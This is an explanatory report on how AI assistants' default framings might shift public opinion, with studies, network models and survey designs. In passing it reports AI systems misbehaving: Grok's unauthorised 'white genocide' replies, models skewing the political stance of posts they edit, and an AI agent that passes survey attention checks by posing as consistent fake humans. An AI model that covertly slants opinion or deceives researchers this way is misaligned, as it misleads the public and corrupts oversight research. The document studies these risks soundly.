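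Between 13 and 18 months after the launch, "delve" appeared in about 44% more science and technology episodes than the comparison predicted. The increases were smaller in education and business podcasts, and sports podcasts had a slight decline. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common, 13 of them clearly so. The researchers found no such rise when they repeated the analysis using 28 earlier dates as false launch dates. Together, the timing, the comparison words and the link with the words ChatGPT favours are strong evidence that ChatGPT was the cause.

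Geng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia*, similarly found that words typical of AI text, such as "significant", became more common in machine learning researchers' abstracts and conference talks. Talks are weaker evidence than unscripted podcasts, because speakers may write them with an AI assistant's help.

Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment to test whether talking to a chatbot can by itself change a person's vocabulary. The 496 participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two words for the same thing, such as "mug" or "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, they described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%. Only 15 participants had noticed anything about the chatbot's choice of words.

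Use of "delve" peaked around mid-2024 and then fell below the level the comparison predicted, by 15% in science and technology podcasts. By then the press and social media had made the word famous as a sign of AI writing, and some speakers probably avoided it. OpenAI's later models also used it less. Words that attracted less attention, such as "meticulous" and "showcase", stayed more common.

### From words to opinions

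Traces like these are good evidence that something in the models' output reached people who were speaking freely, perhaps including some who had never used ChatGPT and picked the words up from colleagues or articles. They also show that an influence can spread widely without most people noticing it, which is how a default framing would have to spread.

Changes in vocabulary are weak evidence of changes in opinion, because people can say "delve" instead of "explore" without changing their minds. Vocabulary may also spread much more easily than views do, since people resist political arguments that conflict with their loyalties but have no reason to resist a synonym. The 44% rise therefore can't be converted into an expected change in beliefs.

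A word with a political meaning would be more informative. If an assistant switched from "illegal immigrants" to "undocumented immigrants" on a known date and podcast guests gradually did the same, that would show its political vocabulary spreading. But some guests might adopt the politer term and still want a stricter border, which is why Djourelova's study of the AP needed a large opinion survey as well as newspaper archives.

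### Blocks, outages and changes of model

Sudden changes in access to an assistant, or in its answers, can serve as natural experiments. The best-studied example is Italy's block of ChatGPT. On 31 March 2023, OpenAI cut off users in Italy after the authorities objected to its handling of personal data, and it restored the service about four weeks later. People in neighbouring countries kept their access, so researchers can use them as a comparison group.

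Economists used the block to study work, but the outcomes described here don't measure what people believe. *Beyond Code* (2025) compared activity on the code-sharing site GitHub by software developers in Italy with that of developers in France and Portugal before, during and after the block. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) found that Italian developers' output fell sizeably but soon recovered, apparently because they found ways around the block. Use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location, increased. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) reports that Google searches for VPNs jumped on the first working day and fell back over the next three.

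A survey of Italians' political opinions during the block would probably have found no effect. ChatGPT was four months old, few people relied on it for political information, and the most committed users were probably the most likely to get around the block. The effects of its earlier answers may not fade after four weeks without it, as the experiments with social media feeds suggest. Above all, a block only allows a comparison between ChatGPT and whatever people use instead, so it can't show what effect a different default framing would have had.

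Outages share the problem of affecting users in many countries at once, and they are far shorter, typically lasting a few hours. Their timing is unrelated to politics, which is an advantage, but many users will wait or open a rival product, and opinions are unlikely to change in that time. Outages could be more useful for measuring exposure. If machine-like comments on a forum dropped sharply whenever ChatGPT was down, researchers could estimate how many of them ChatGPT normally writes.

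The change to Grok's instructions in May 2025 altered its answers but not people's access to it, so it bears more directly on framing than a change in access would. For some hours on 14 May, Grok replied to unrelated posts on X with remarks about an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa. Its maker, xAI, blamed an unauthorised change to its instructions. The replies were public, so a researcher could identify many of the people who received or read them. However, measuring an effect on beliefs would have required a survey that was already asking X users about South Africa that week. The incident was also so conspicuous that news coverage soon reached people who had seen none of the replies, and many readers encountered the claim as an example of a malfunctioning AI. A subtle slant in ordinary answers might affect beliefs quite differently.

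A change of default model is the most relevant of these events because it affects most users of a product, lasts for months or years, and can alter the framing of every answer. In May 2024, for example, GPT-4o replaced GPT-3.5 as the default model for free ChatGPT users. The podcast study covers this period, and "delve" began to decline at about that time. However, the researchers measured only word use, and they could not separate the new model's effect from that of the word's growing notoriety.

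A study of beliefs could compare free users, whose model changed that month, with paying users, who already had access to a more advanced one. The comparison would work only if the two groups' opinions had been changing in parallel beforehand, which is doubtful because the groups differ in income and in how they use AI. Researchers would also need to know in which direction the framing had changed on each issue. If GPT-4o gave more space to workers' pay when discussing strikes than GPT-3.5 had, but described immigration in much the same way, a framing effect should shift free users' opinions on strikes but not on immigration. A shift on both would suggest that something other than the framing was responsible.

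<!-- Note for the editor, not for print: no page was supplied on Grok's May 2025 prompt change or on the date Italy's block ended; both come from memory and need checking. No search was made for belief studies that use the Grok change or changes of default model, and only a brief one for outages, so the text does not say whether such studies exist. The table of period averages and the regression-to-the-mean reading are calculated from Wang et al.'s main, subgroup and falsification tables. -->

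## Calculating population effects from individual effects

An experiment can show how much an assistant changes the views of the people who take part. Multiplying that figure by the number of users doesn't give the effect on a whole country, because most users never see the framing in question and those who do can influence people who don't.

The UBI experiment by Velez and colleagues shows how large the error can be. One conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against people's views moved those views by 0.36 SD. If 40% of adults use an assistant, which is close to ChatGPT's share in Pew's survey, multiplying the two figures gives 0.14 SD for the population. But that assumes every user has such a conversation. When people could talk to a covertly persuasive assistant about whatever they liked, eight weeks of use moved their views by only 0.034 SD. If the views of non-users stay the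 same, the population moves by 40% of that, or 0.014 SD.

On a question that divides the public evenly, a shift of 0.014 SD is about half a percentage point. This assumes that opinions follow a bell curve with the dividing line in the middle, so a shift of 0.1 SD moves about 4% of people across it. The 0.14 SD from the careless calculation would be almost six points.

The half-point estimate already accounts for users who never read anything about UBI, so reducing it again for low exposure would count low exposure twice. The estimate is still rough. The assistant argued against each person's view, so the estimate applies to a default framing only if pushing everyone in the same direction would have an equally strong effect. Statistical uncertainty in the 0.034 alone gives a range from zero to about 1.1 points.

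If half a percentage point of the vote moves from one side to the other, the margin changes by a full point. That half-point shift is more than twice the national effect that DellaVigna and Kaplan estimated for Fox News in 2000, so a small average effect on users may still do harm in an election.

### Receiving a message and accepting it

Before comparing newer chatbots with campaign advertisements, some of the same researchers worked out how many votes a campaign could win with a chatbot. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) treated persuasion as two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it, and measured each separately.

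In an experiment to measure acceptance, Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued that immigrants without legal status should qualify for lower college tuition. Support rose by about 13 percentage points immediately and was still about 5 points higher five weeks later. A three-minute video of a teacher making the case had about the same effect.

To measure how many people would choose to talk to a chatbot, researchers bought advertisements on Meta's platforms that offered people $1 to do so. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisements, 73 (0.9%) sent the chatbot at least two messages. Multiplying 0.9% by the lasting 5-point effect gives 0.04 points, less than a hundredth of the effect in the survey experiment. If 130 million American adults saw the advertisements, about 1.1 million would have a conversation and the campaign would gain about 57,000 supporters.

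The researchers estimated that a chatbot would cost a campaign between $48 and $74 per vote, against $100 for video advertisements on YouTube. That comparison depends heavily on how much of each effect would survive outside a survey. The researchers asked 12 academics and campaign professionals to estimate this for video. The median answer was 14%, but the researchers used the lowest, 1%, to be cautious. At 14%, video advertisements would cost about $7 per vote, far less than the chatbot. The researchers also assumed that the chatbot would lose none of its effect outside the survey, although they found that survey participants engaged with it more readily than people who came from Meta.

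Newer chatbots are more persuasive, but this makes little difference because the result depends mostly on the 0.9%. If the lasting effect were 50% larger, the result would rise only from 0.04 to 0.07 points.

The developer of a popular assistant doesn't have to recruit users. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that some content reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, while very persuasive messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones. A slight lean in a widely used assistant could therefore change a population's beliefs more than a highly persuasive campaign chatbot could. To match the campaign's 0.04 points, a default that reached 40% of adults would need to move those adults by only 0.11 points on average.

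### The case for expecting small effects

In *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026) expect AI mostly to reinforce people's existing habits. They think most people will still see little political news, and that it will remain difficult to change public opinion lastingly on a large scale. Velez is one of the four authors, and the UBI experiment later that year fits the prediction. Its participants were registered voters in an election year, but only about 0.7% of their conversations were about the midterms.

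Velez and colleagues suggest that the people who raise politics with a chatbot tend to be the most politically engaged, whose attitudes are usually the hardest to change. If so, the people with the most exposure would be persuaded the least, and multiplying average exposure by average effect would overestimate the effect on the population.

Suppose a framing would move half of all users by 0.1 SD if they saw it and have no effect on the rest. If half of all users see it, multiplying the average effect (0.05 SD) by the share who see it gives 0.025 SD. But if the users who see it are the ones it can't move, the true effect is zero. For an obscure ballot measure, the same calculation could underestimate the effect, because the people who ask an assistant may be those who haven't yet formed a view.

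The argument for small effects applies better to campaigns than to defaults. Campaign messages face organised opposition and stop after the election. The AP's change of wording kept reaching readers, and its effect on opinion had not faded after four years. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* also makes an exception for governments that control AI development and could build their preferred narratives into the models. Those narratives would appear in ordinary answers, so the exception covers one of the main ways a default could acquire a consistent lean.

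### When AI edits what people tell each other

The half-point estimate assumed that non-users' views stay the same. But people who never open an assistant still read posts that others wrote with one. For more than two years, for example, LinkedIn offered an AI tool for improving posts.

In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Stratis Tsirtsis and colleagues tested whether AI writing tools change the opinions expressed in a post. They gave nine models human-written texts on 13 contested topics and asked for a new or improved post that kept the writer's voice and meaning. Software scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). The researchers excluded edits that reversed the writer's position, since few people would publish those.

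The models still shifted the posts, and the 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 moved them towards the "in favour" side on feminism, gun control and every other topic except atheism. Models from different companies mostly leaned the same way, so their effects would not cancel out if people used rival products. A model's stated opinion only moderately predicted how it edited posts (a correlation of 0.41). On atheism, the models expressed favourable opinions but tended to make posts less favourable, so anyone auditing only their direct answers would have got the direction of the effect wrong.

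The scores came from software that correctly classified about 87% of the human-written social media posts. It might score a post as more committed just because it is more fluent, so evidence from human readers is useful. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 1,501 British adults write paragraphs about political issues, then edit AI versions until these reflected their opinions. About 10,000 other people rated the paragraphs without knowing which were AI-assisted. They rated the AI-assisted writers' opinions as 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale.

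The writers changed the AI's text only 23% of the time and preferred it to their own in 63% of cases, so they would probably have published many of these distortions. In a further study, adding an instruction to preserve the writer's stance did not significantly reduce the effect. AI-assisted writing also persuaded readers more when it was more distorted.

However, an AI can make people sound more extreme without pushing them all in one direction. If it makes supporters of gun control sound keener and opponents sound angrier, the average message may stay the same while the two sides appear further apart. The British study therefore confirms that edits can change how readers see an opinion, but not that the edits all favor the same side.

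### One instruction in Grok

AI can also mediate communication between people by explaining a post to its readers. Tsirtsis and colleagues studied X's "Explain this post" button, which prompts Grok for context. They ran the button's published instructions on 39 posts that supported abortion rights and 39 that opposed them, collected 1,170 claims, and had another model classify them.

When a post supported abortion rights, 35% of Grok's claims backed the post's position and 10% opposed it. When a post opposed abortion, more than half backed the post's position and 4% opposed it. The researchers then removed each of the four guidelines in the instructions in turn. One guideline told Grok to "Provide truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary". ("Based" is internet slang for being unafraid to state unpopular opinions.) When the researchers removed that guideline,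 they could no longer detect a difference in how Grok treated the two sides.

This is good evidence that one sentence in a product's instructions can produce a political lean, but it covers only one subject, and the posts dated from 2016. The lean was also the opposite of Gemma's, whose edits favoured abortion rights. The effect of AI on a debate may therefore depend on whether people mostly use it for editing or for explanations, and on which company's product they use.

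### A model of how a lean spreads

To work out how such changes could affect a whole network, Tsirtsis and colleagues extended a model that Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990. Each opinion is a number from 0 to 1. In each round, a person's new opinion is a weighted average of their original opinion and the opinions they hear from the people who influence them. The weight on the original opinion is the person's stubbornness. Someone with a stubbornness of 0.2 takes 20% of their new opinion from their original one and 80% from others.

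The extension puts an AI between speaker and listener. It preserves a share *m* of each message and replaces the rest with its neutral point *v*, the one opinion that it would pass on unchanged:

opinion heard = m × speaker's opinion + (1 − m) × v

The mathematics is simplest when everyone has the same original opinion, x₀, and the same stubbornness, s. Opinion settles at the value x that another round would leave unchanged:

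x = s·x₀ + (1 − s)[m·x + (1 − m)v]

Solving for x gives:

x = [s·x₀ + (1 − s)(1 − m)v] / [1 − m(1 − s)]

Suppose everyone starts at 0.5, the AI preserves 90% of each message, and its neutral point is 0.8. A message sent at 0.5 then arrives as 0.53, a shift of 0.03.

If stubbornness is 0.2, the first round moves everyone to 0.524. In the second round, people's messages start from this new opinion, the AI shifts them again, and opinion reaches 0.541. Each round adds 72% as much as the one before (0.9 × 0.8), so opinion eventually settles at 0.586. The total rise of 0.086 is almost three times the shift in the first message. If stubbornness is 0.5, each round adds only 45% as much as the one before, and opinion settles 0.027 above its starting point, slightly less than the shift in the first message.

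The final opinion is a weighted average of the initial opinion, x₀, and the AI's neutral point, v, with weights of s and (1 − s)(1 − m). If stubbornness, s, is 0.2 and the AI replaces 10% of each message, these weights are 0.2 and 0.08. The AI's neutral point therefore makes up 29% of the final opinion (0.08/0.28), even though the AI replaces only 10% of each message. The formula doesn't include other people's opinions because they are also mixtures of x₀ and v.

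The network amplifies the AI's shift whenever m(1 − s) is greater than s. If the AI preserves 90% of each message (m = 0.9), this happens when stubbornness (s) is below about 0.47. The same condition applies when people start with different opinions, provided they are equally stubborn and influence is balanced, as it is between friends who affect each other equally.

### Why conversation alone does not amplify an effect

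In this model, conversations between people don't always magnify an assistant's influence. Suppose an assistant changes its users' original opinions once and has no further part in the discussion. Users then influence their friends, but the friends also pull them back. With balanced influence and equal stubbornness, the average change across the population stays exactly the same, so the 0.014 SD from the earlier example would spread from users to non-users without growing.

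The amplification occurs because the AI alters every message in every round. In the equations, the AI acts like an additional neighbour whose opinion never changes, so an assistant that people consulted repeatedly about the same issue could have a similar effect. A voter who asks one question about a ballot measure is closer to the case without amplification.

The model also implies that removing the AI would eventually return opinion to where it would have been without it, because the model treats people's original opinions as fixed. In the experiment on X, however, switching off the algorithm did not move opinions back. If people gradually come to treat their new opinions as their own, the effect could last longer than the model predicts, and perhaps grow larger.

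### From the equation to a real network

Tsirtsis and colleagues ran simulations on real follower networks, including one with about 80,000 Twitter users and 1.7 million connections. They assigned the users opinions at random and applied shifts estimated from Gemma's edits. When 60% of users had the AI edit all their posts, average opinion on abortion moved in the direction of the edits. The shift was largest when users were less stubborn, opinion was almost evenly divided, and the edits favored the minority. In the most extreme case, the shift was 8.9 times the AI's one-off effect on users' original opinions.

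In the uniform version of the model, a multiplier that high requires a stubbornness of about 0.1 or less, meaning people take at least nine-tenths of their opinion from others. A large multiplier can also be misleading, because nine times a tiny effect may still be small.

The share of messages that the AI edits matters just as much. The table shows how far average opinion rises on the scale from 0 to 1, using the equation above with the same values of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.8. The last column assumes that the AI edits one in ten of the messages each person hears.

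| Stubbornness | AI edits every message | AI edits one message in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.086 | 0.012 |
| 0.5 | 0.027 | 0.003 |
| 0.8 | 0.007 | 0.001 |

The largest result is about a hundred times the smallest, even though the AI treats each message identically in every case. Even a very accurate audit of how the AI treats messages could therefore leave the effect on the population almost unknown.

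Researchers have tested the original Friedkin-Johnsen model in experiments with people, but nobody has measured how stubborn people are when they read AI-edited posts about abortion or strikes. Nobody knows what share of the political messages an ordinary person reads has passed through an AI. The dormitory experiment in Beijing measured how often students passed on facts, but its results for attitudes were mixed.

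There is also little evidence on whether a private conversation with a chatbot affects later conversations between people. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026), 83 participants prepared for an online discussion by talking to a chatbot. Those whose chatbot had consistently disagreed with them changed their opinions more, and those whose chatbot had always agreed with them used more agreeable language with their human partner. This suggests that a chatbot's influence can carry over into conversations between people, but 83 participants are too few to estimate how strongly opinions spread.

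The model's users also read no newspapers, experience no outside events and never discount a post because it sounds like AI. The simulations therefore show that a small lean could grow as it spreads, but not that one has done so. Multiplying the half-point from the UBI example by 8.9 would be meaningless, because the half-point comes from occasional remarks to an assistant's users, while the 8.9 comes from a simulated network in which an AI edits every post from most users.

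## Study designs that could detect a population-level shift

If 40% of adults used an assistant as persuasive as the one in the UBI experiment, support for an evenly contested policy might change by about half a percentage point, far too little for an ordinary opinion poll to detect.

### How many people a study needs

Suppose pollsters ask about banning railway strikes in two separate polls, one before an assistant's default changes and one after, and true support differs by half a percentage point. Each poll will be slightly off by chance, and the standard error measures the typical size of that error. If opinion is evenly split and *n* people answer each poll, the standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.25 ÷ n), where 0.25 is the variance of a yes-or-no answer.

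Researchers usually aim for 80% statistical power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists. The true difference must then be 2.8 standard errors. That is 1.96 to pass the usual test of statistical significance, plus 0.84 so that the estimate passes it four times out of five. Solving for *n* gives:

n = 2 × 0.25 × 2.8² ÷ 0.005² ≈ 157,000

Each poll therefore needs about 157,000 people. A typical poll of 1,000 can reliably detect only changes of about six points or more. Asking people how strongly they agree, instead of asking a yes-or-no question, gets more information from each person and could cut the number needed to about 100,000.

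To show what caused a change, researchers also need a comparison group, such as areas that kept the old default. Suppose they survey 500 people in each of 200 areas, and half of the areas have the new default. People in the same area tend to have similar opinions, so 500 neighbours provide less information than 500 people from across the country. The intra-area correlation measures this similarity. A value of 0.01 sounds negligible, but on an evenly split question it means that true support typically differs from the national average by five points. The loss of information is:

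1 + (500 − 1) × 0.01 = 5.99

The 50,000 people under each default give only as much precision as about 8,300 independent respondents (50,000 ÷ 5.99). The standard error is 0.77 points, so the smallest difference the study can reliably detect is about 2.2 points (2.8 × 0.77). Interviewing every adult in each area would lower this only to about 2.0 points, because the remaining noise comes from differences between areas.

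Asking the same people before the change helps much more. If their earlier answers explain three quarters of the variance, both within and between areas, the standard error halves, because it depends on the square root of the remaining variance. The smallest detectable difference then falls to 1.1 points. Three quarters is realistic for a good set of questions. In the UBI experiment by Velez and colleagues, the standard error is less than half of what a raw comparison of the same groups would give, which implies that information from before the experiment explained about four-fifths of the variance. Even then, detecting a difference of half a point would take about 940 areas and 470,000 respondents.

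Advertisers also struggle to detect small average effects when individuals vary widely. *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2013) analysed 25 online experiments with large American retailers and financial firms. In a typical retail campaign, advertisements that earned a 25% return would raise sales by 35 cents per person, while individual spending had a standard deviation of $75. An experiment with two million people would detect such an effect about 95% of the time, compared with 26% for one with 200,000.

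*The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2015) reports that the typical confidence interval for a campaign's return was more than 100 percentage points wide, so a firm might not have known whether it had lost half its money or made a 50% profit. A half-point shift in opinion is about twice as large, relative to the noise, as the effect of those advertisements, but researchers have to ask people what they think, while advertisers can count sales automatically.

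### Assigning defaults to whole regions

A developer could run the most convincing study by randomising its defaults in two stages. It would first randomly choose the share of users in each area who get the new default, then randomly choose those users. *Optimal Design of Experiments in the Presence of Interference* (Baird, Bohren and colleagues, 2017) shows how this design measures spillovers as well as the effect on the people treated.

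In the imaginary country with the railway debate, half of adults use the assistant. Suppose that in some areas all users keep the worker default, and in others 80% of users get the passenger default. The effects are larger than anyone should expect, to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Group | Support for a ban |
|---|---|
| Everyone in areas with no passenger default | 40.0% |
| Users with the passenger default, in 80% areas | 42.0% |
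| Users with the worker default, in 80% areas | 41.0% |
| Non-users, in 80% areas | 40.6% |

A trial that compared users only within the 80% areas would find a one-point effect. Since 40% of adults there have the passenger default, this would imply a population-level shift of 0.4 points. Comparing those areas with the untreated ones gives the true figure, 1.2 points, because the passenger default also changed the views of people who never saw it.

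Adding areas where 20% or 50% of users get the new default would show whether spillovers grow as more people are exposed. However, Baird and colleagues show that varying the share reduces the power to detect the average effect, so with few areas it is better to assign most of them to the highest and lowest shares. Researchers must also distinguish the share of users treated from the share of residents. Baird and colleagues mention a study that offered treatment to 80% of sampled households but had sampled only every fourth household, so it treated 20% of the neighbourhood. Likewise, an assistant that 40% of adults use can directly expose at most 40% of them.

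The design's main weakness is its assumption that effects stay within each area. If untreated areas shift too, as probably happened through Facebook after the AP changed its wording, the study understates the effect. With larger areas, more of people's conversations stay within one area, but there are fewer areas to compare. The United States has about 210 television markets and more than 3,000 counties, so a study that needed 940 areas would have to use counties.

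Testing many topics at once would largely solve the sample size problem. The developer could write two defaults for each of 20 topics and toss a coin for each topic in each area to choose between them. One area might get the new default on strikes and the old one on rents. Because the coin tosses are independent, chance errors on different topics tend to cancel out, even if an area leans left on all of them. Averaging over 20 topics divides the smallest detectable effect by the square root of 20, or about 4.5, so the study with 200 areas could detect an average shift of half a point without using earlier answers. It would show whether defaults in general change opinion, but it could not give a reliable figure for strikes alone. It would also work less well if the framing of strikes changed people's views on rents.

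Researchers would need the developer's record of which default each account had, and surveys of users and non-users in every area. *Statistical Inference and Power Analysis for Direct and Spillover Effects* (2020) provides methods for planning such a study, and suggests running the experiment in successive rounds to see how spillovers develop. The technical work is modest, since a default can be a few lines of instructions that vary with a user's location. Getting the developer's permission is much harder, because it would be paying for evidence that its product changes people's politics.

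### Introducing a default gradually

A company that wouldn't keep two defaults indefinitely might agree to introduce a new one slowly. It could switch 20 of the 200 areas each month, in random order, while a panel of residents answered the same questions monthly. Researchers would compare areas that had switched with those that hadn't yet. This resembles the spread of Fox News from town to town, except that the order would be random.

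Only areas still waiting to switch make a fair comparison. If opinion in the first areas is still moving when the last ones switch, comparing late areas with early ones will make the later effect look too small. All the areas will have switched after ten months, so the study can't measure an effect that takes years to build. A company could fix this by leaving a few areas on the old default for longer.

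Panel members who have to answer a question about railway strikes every month may start asking an assistant about the strikes, which raises their exposure above its normal level. Researchers can check for this by also surveying new people each month.

A staggered rollout is more practical than a permanent split because companies already test changes on some accounts before releasing them to everyone. But those tests usually compare individual accounts and may last only days. To detect a population-level shift, a company would have to randomise the order in which areas receive the change and leave months between the steps.

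### When an update reaches everyone at once

When an update changes the default framing everywhere, researchers can compare people or areas by how much they used the assistant beforehand, as Djourelova did with newspapers' reliance on the AP. They need to measure use before the update because the update itself can attract users or drive them away.

Comparing areas with different levels of use loses a lot of statistical power. Suppose an update shifts national opinion by half a percentage point when 40% of adults use the assistant. If the whole effect is on users, they move by 1.25 points on average. The gap between areas where 50% and 30% of adults use it is then only a quarter of a point. That is half the national shift, so detecting it requires four times the sample, or almost 630,000 people in each group.

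A bigger threat is that heavy users differ from light users in other ways. Lewis and Rao give the example of an advertisement that needs to persuade only one person in 6,000 to buy to pay for itself. If the people who see it were already 10 percentage points more likely to buy, that difference would be 600 times as large as the advertisement's effect. For opinion, a half-point gap between two equal groups accounts for only 0.0025% of the variance in their answers. An uncontrolled difference between heavy and light users that explained just 0.01% of the variance would shift the estimate by a full point.

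Statistical controls can't be accurate enough on their own, so the comparison also needs placebo topics, which are subjects on which the assistant's answers did not change. If an update altered the framing of strikes but not of abortion, researchers could subtract each person's change of opinion on abortion from their change on strikes. This removes the effect of anything that moved heavy users' opinions in general, but not of an event that affected only their views on strikes, such as a walkout in the cities where they live.

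An even better test is possible if the update moved some framings to the left and others to the right. Researchers would publish their predictions for each topic before looking at the survey results. A general drift in heavy users' politics could produce the predicted changes in one direction but not both. This design is relatively cheap and doesn't need the company's help, provided that someone archived the assistant's answers and surveyed people's use before the update.

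### Encouraging people to use one assistant rather than another

Researchers can also create differences in exposure themselves by randomly offering people a free subscription to one of two rival assistants, then surveying everyone some months later. The Beijing experiment with free VPN access showed that an offer alone may do little, so participants would probably need reminders or small payments to start using the assistant.

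Suppose the offer changes which assistant 30% of participants mainly use, and the choice of assistant moves those people by 0.1 SD. The average difference between the groups is then 0.03 SD. Detecting it takes about 17,400 people per group, or about 4,400 if earlier answers explain three quarters of the variance. A well-funded project could manage samples of that size, but recruitment would be hard. If people enrolled at the same rate as the voters Velez and colleagues invited by email, finding 8,800 participants would take about ten million invitations.

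The two products being compared differ in accuracy, style and features as well as framing. To isolate the framing, researchers could build their own assistant, as Velez and colleagues did, and randomly assign participants to one of two ordinary default framings, with no instruction to persuade. This would be the cleanest test of how a default affects its users. But participants would know they were in a study, and some would also keep using ChatGPT.

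An encouragement design can measure a population-level shift only if researchers offer AI assistant subscriptions to whole groups, such as halls of residence or workplaces, and also survey the people who don't take them up.

### Tracing claims that only one model makes

Researchers could trace a distinctive error or argument from an assistant into what people believe. They would first put thousands of questions to several models to find a tracer claim, one that a single model makes often and that other models and websites hardly ever make, such as a wrong date for the Seattle strike or an unusual argument against rent control. They would then survey the public to see whether belief in the claim is more common among that model's users and the people they talk to.

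The spread of a rare claim is much easier to detect than a small change in a common opinion, because few people would pick the rare claim by chance. If 0.2% of non-users and 0.7% of users pick the same wrong date, detecting that half-point difference takes about 2,800 people in each group, compared with 157,000 for a half-point difference on an evenly split question.

The main threat is that the model and some of its users may have learned the error from the same source, such as an old textbook. It would help to search newspaper and web archives from before the model's release for the error, and to track the belief after an update corrects it. If the belief then stops spreading to new users, the model was probably the source. The error also becomes less useful as a tracer over time, because people post AI answers online and other models may learn from them.

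Researchers should not plant falsehoods to use as tracers. Doing so would let them control the timing, but it would deceive people, and a false claim that spread widely enough to be useful would be hard to withdraw. The mistakes and arguments that models already produce are enough to serve as tracers.

This method is feasible now, and it could show that an assistant has influenced people who have never used one. But it only measures how far content spreads, so it could count someone who learned a wrong date without changing their view of strikes. An unusual argument is a better tracer than a date because people who repeat it may also have accepted its conclusion, but researchers would still have to survey them to find out.

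### Measuring what people saw

All these designs depend on a continuous record of the answers assistants give in the products people actually use. Metaxa and Engler point out that smartphones may run smaller, less capable models, so an assistant could frame an issue differently on different devices.

Researchers also need to know which people asked about the topic, and memory is unreliable. With consent, a browser extension or an export of someone's chat history can provide an exact record. Researchers could then resubmit the person's old questions to the assistant under each default and measure how much the answers differ. Velez and colleagues used a similar replay to predict which participants would hear about UBI most often. Because the prediction uses only questions from before the experiment, the new default can't have influenced it. People who agree to share their chats may differ from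 those who refuse, so a study should use these records to estimate exposure and a broader survey to measure opinion.

A control group ideally does everything the treated group does except encounter the framing. At the end of the UBI experiment, people who were not due to argue about UBI chatted with an AI about their impressions of autumn, so that the experience of chatting would not affect the comparison. Surveys should also include non-users, although spillovers keep them from being a pure control group.

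Follow-up should last at least a year, with some surveys after the framing has changed back. Otherwise researchers can't distinguish a lasting shift from one that fades within weeks. Long studies lose participants, and the losses are especially harmful if one default framing annoys people enough to make them leave. Even over eight weeks, about a fifth of participants in the UBI experiment did not complete the final survey.

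### Survey answers that AI wrote

*The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an AI agent that passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks while posing as a human respondent. The agent gave each imaginary person a consistent age, income and set of opinions, and made typing errors. It could also work out what a researcher hoped to find and answer accordingly.

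Westwood showed what such an agent can do but didn't measure how many are taking surveys. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026) used five tests to look for them. Only 2.4% of people failed these tests in person, but the failure rate on seven online platforms ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on a service that recruits through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Some failures may have come from people pasting in text. One specially built agent escaped detection, but it cost $6.23 per survey to run and would have earned $1.

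Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood's work overstates the danger and mixes up separate risks. One of them works for Prolific and another has advised it, but the low failure rate that Zhang and colleagues found on Prolific partly supports their argument. But the tests may not catch real people who use AI to help with their answers. In a pilot study described in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (2026), 45% of Prolific participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open-ended question. People who use AI often copy and paste, but doing so doesn't prove that these participants used it.

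AI-written survey answers are a bigger problem for research on default framing than for most survey research, because a new default may change them directly. Suppose AI writes 5% of the answers to a poll, and an update makes it ten points more likely to support a ban on strikes. Measured support rises by half a point, although nobody has changed their mind. Randomising the default doesn't solve this, since respondents in the treated areas who use AI to fill in the survey would be using the new default. In a tracer study, a respondent who pasted in a chatbot's answer would appear to have learned the chatbot's distinctive error.

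Researchers can screen out suspicious responses. When Zhang and colleagues did this on the worst platform, the average rating of how ethical it is to use AI in surveys fell from 2.33 to 1.22, much closer to the 0.85 among people tested in person. It is safer to interview a random sample face to face or by telephone and check whether the online results agree.

Election results avoid the problem completely because they record what voters did. They also cover everybody who voted, so the only remaining noise is variation between areas. If past results explained 95% of the differences between areas, a study with 200 areas could detect an effect of about 0.44 points. The 95% figure is plausible for a contest between two established parties but not for a ballot measure on a new subject. Votes also depend on turnout, and deliberately varying a political default during a real election raises the most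 serious ethical objections.

### What companies hold and what researchers can get

Outsiders can audit an assistant, survey the public and collect chats from volunteers. But only the developer knows which instructions and filters each account had on a given day, how many people in each area asked about a topic, and what its tests of alternative versions showed.

European law may give researchers some of the data these studies need. On 31 August 2026, the European Union classified ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under its Digital Services Act. According to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the additional obligations, which include assessing risks to elections. Article 40 of the Act gives researchers access to data that are already public on the service, and lets academics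 vetted by a national regulator request internal data to study risks to society.

It is unclear how much of ChatGPT this covers. The classification rests on its search function, but many conversations never search the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, think there is a case that ordinary chat counts as a related system whose risks OpenAI must assess. They expect that the answer will become clear only as the Commission supervises the company. If chat falls outside the rules, researchers could lose access to the conversations in which an assistant relies on what it learned in training.

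The procedure has been slow. The European Commission reported that regulators had received 49 applications for internal data by 19 May 2026, mostly concerning social media. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), a set of conference notes, reports that Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS said in September that regulators had not approved any. Applicants must work at a research institution, meet strict security standards and apply separately for each platform. One of the first requests came from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, which asked how many people still visit websites after a search instead of only reading Google's AI summary. The answer would help show how much a summary's default framing competes with other sources.

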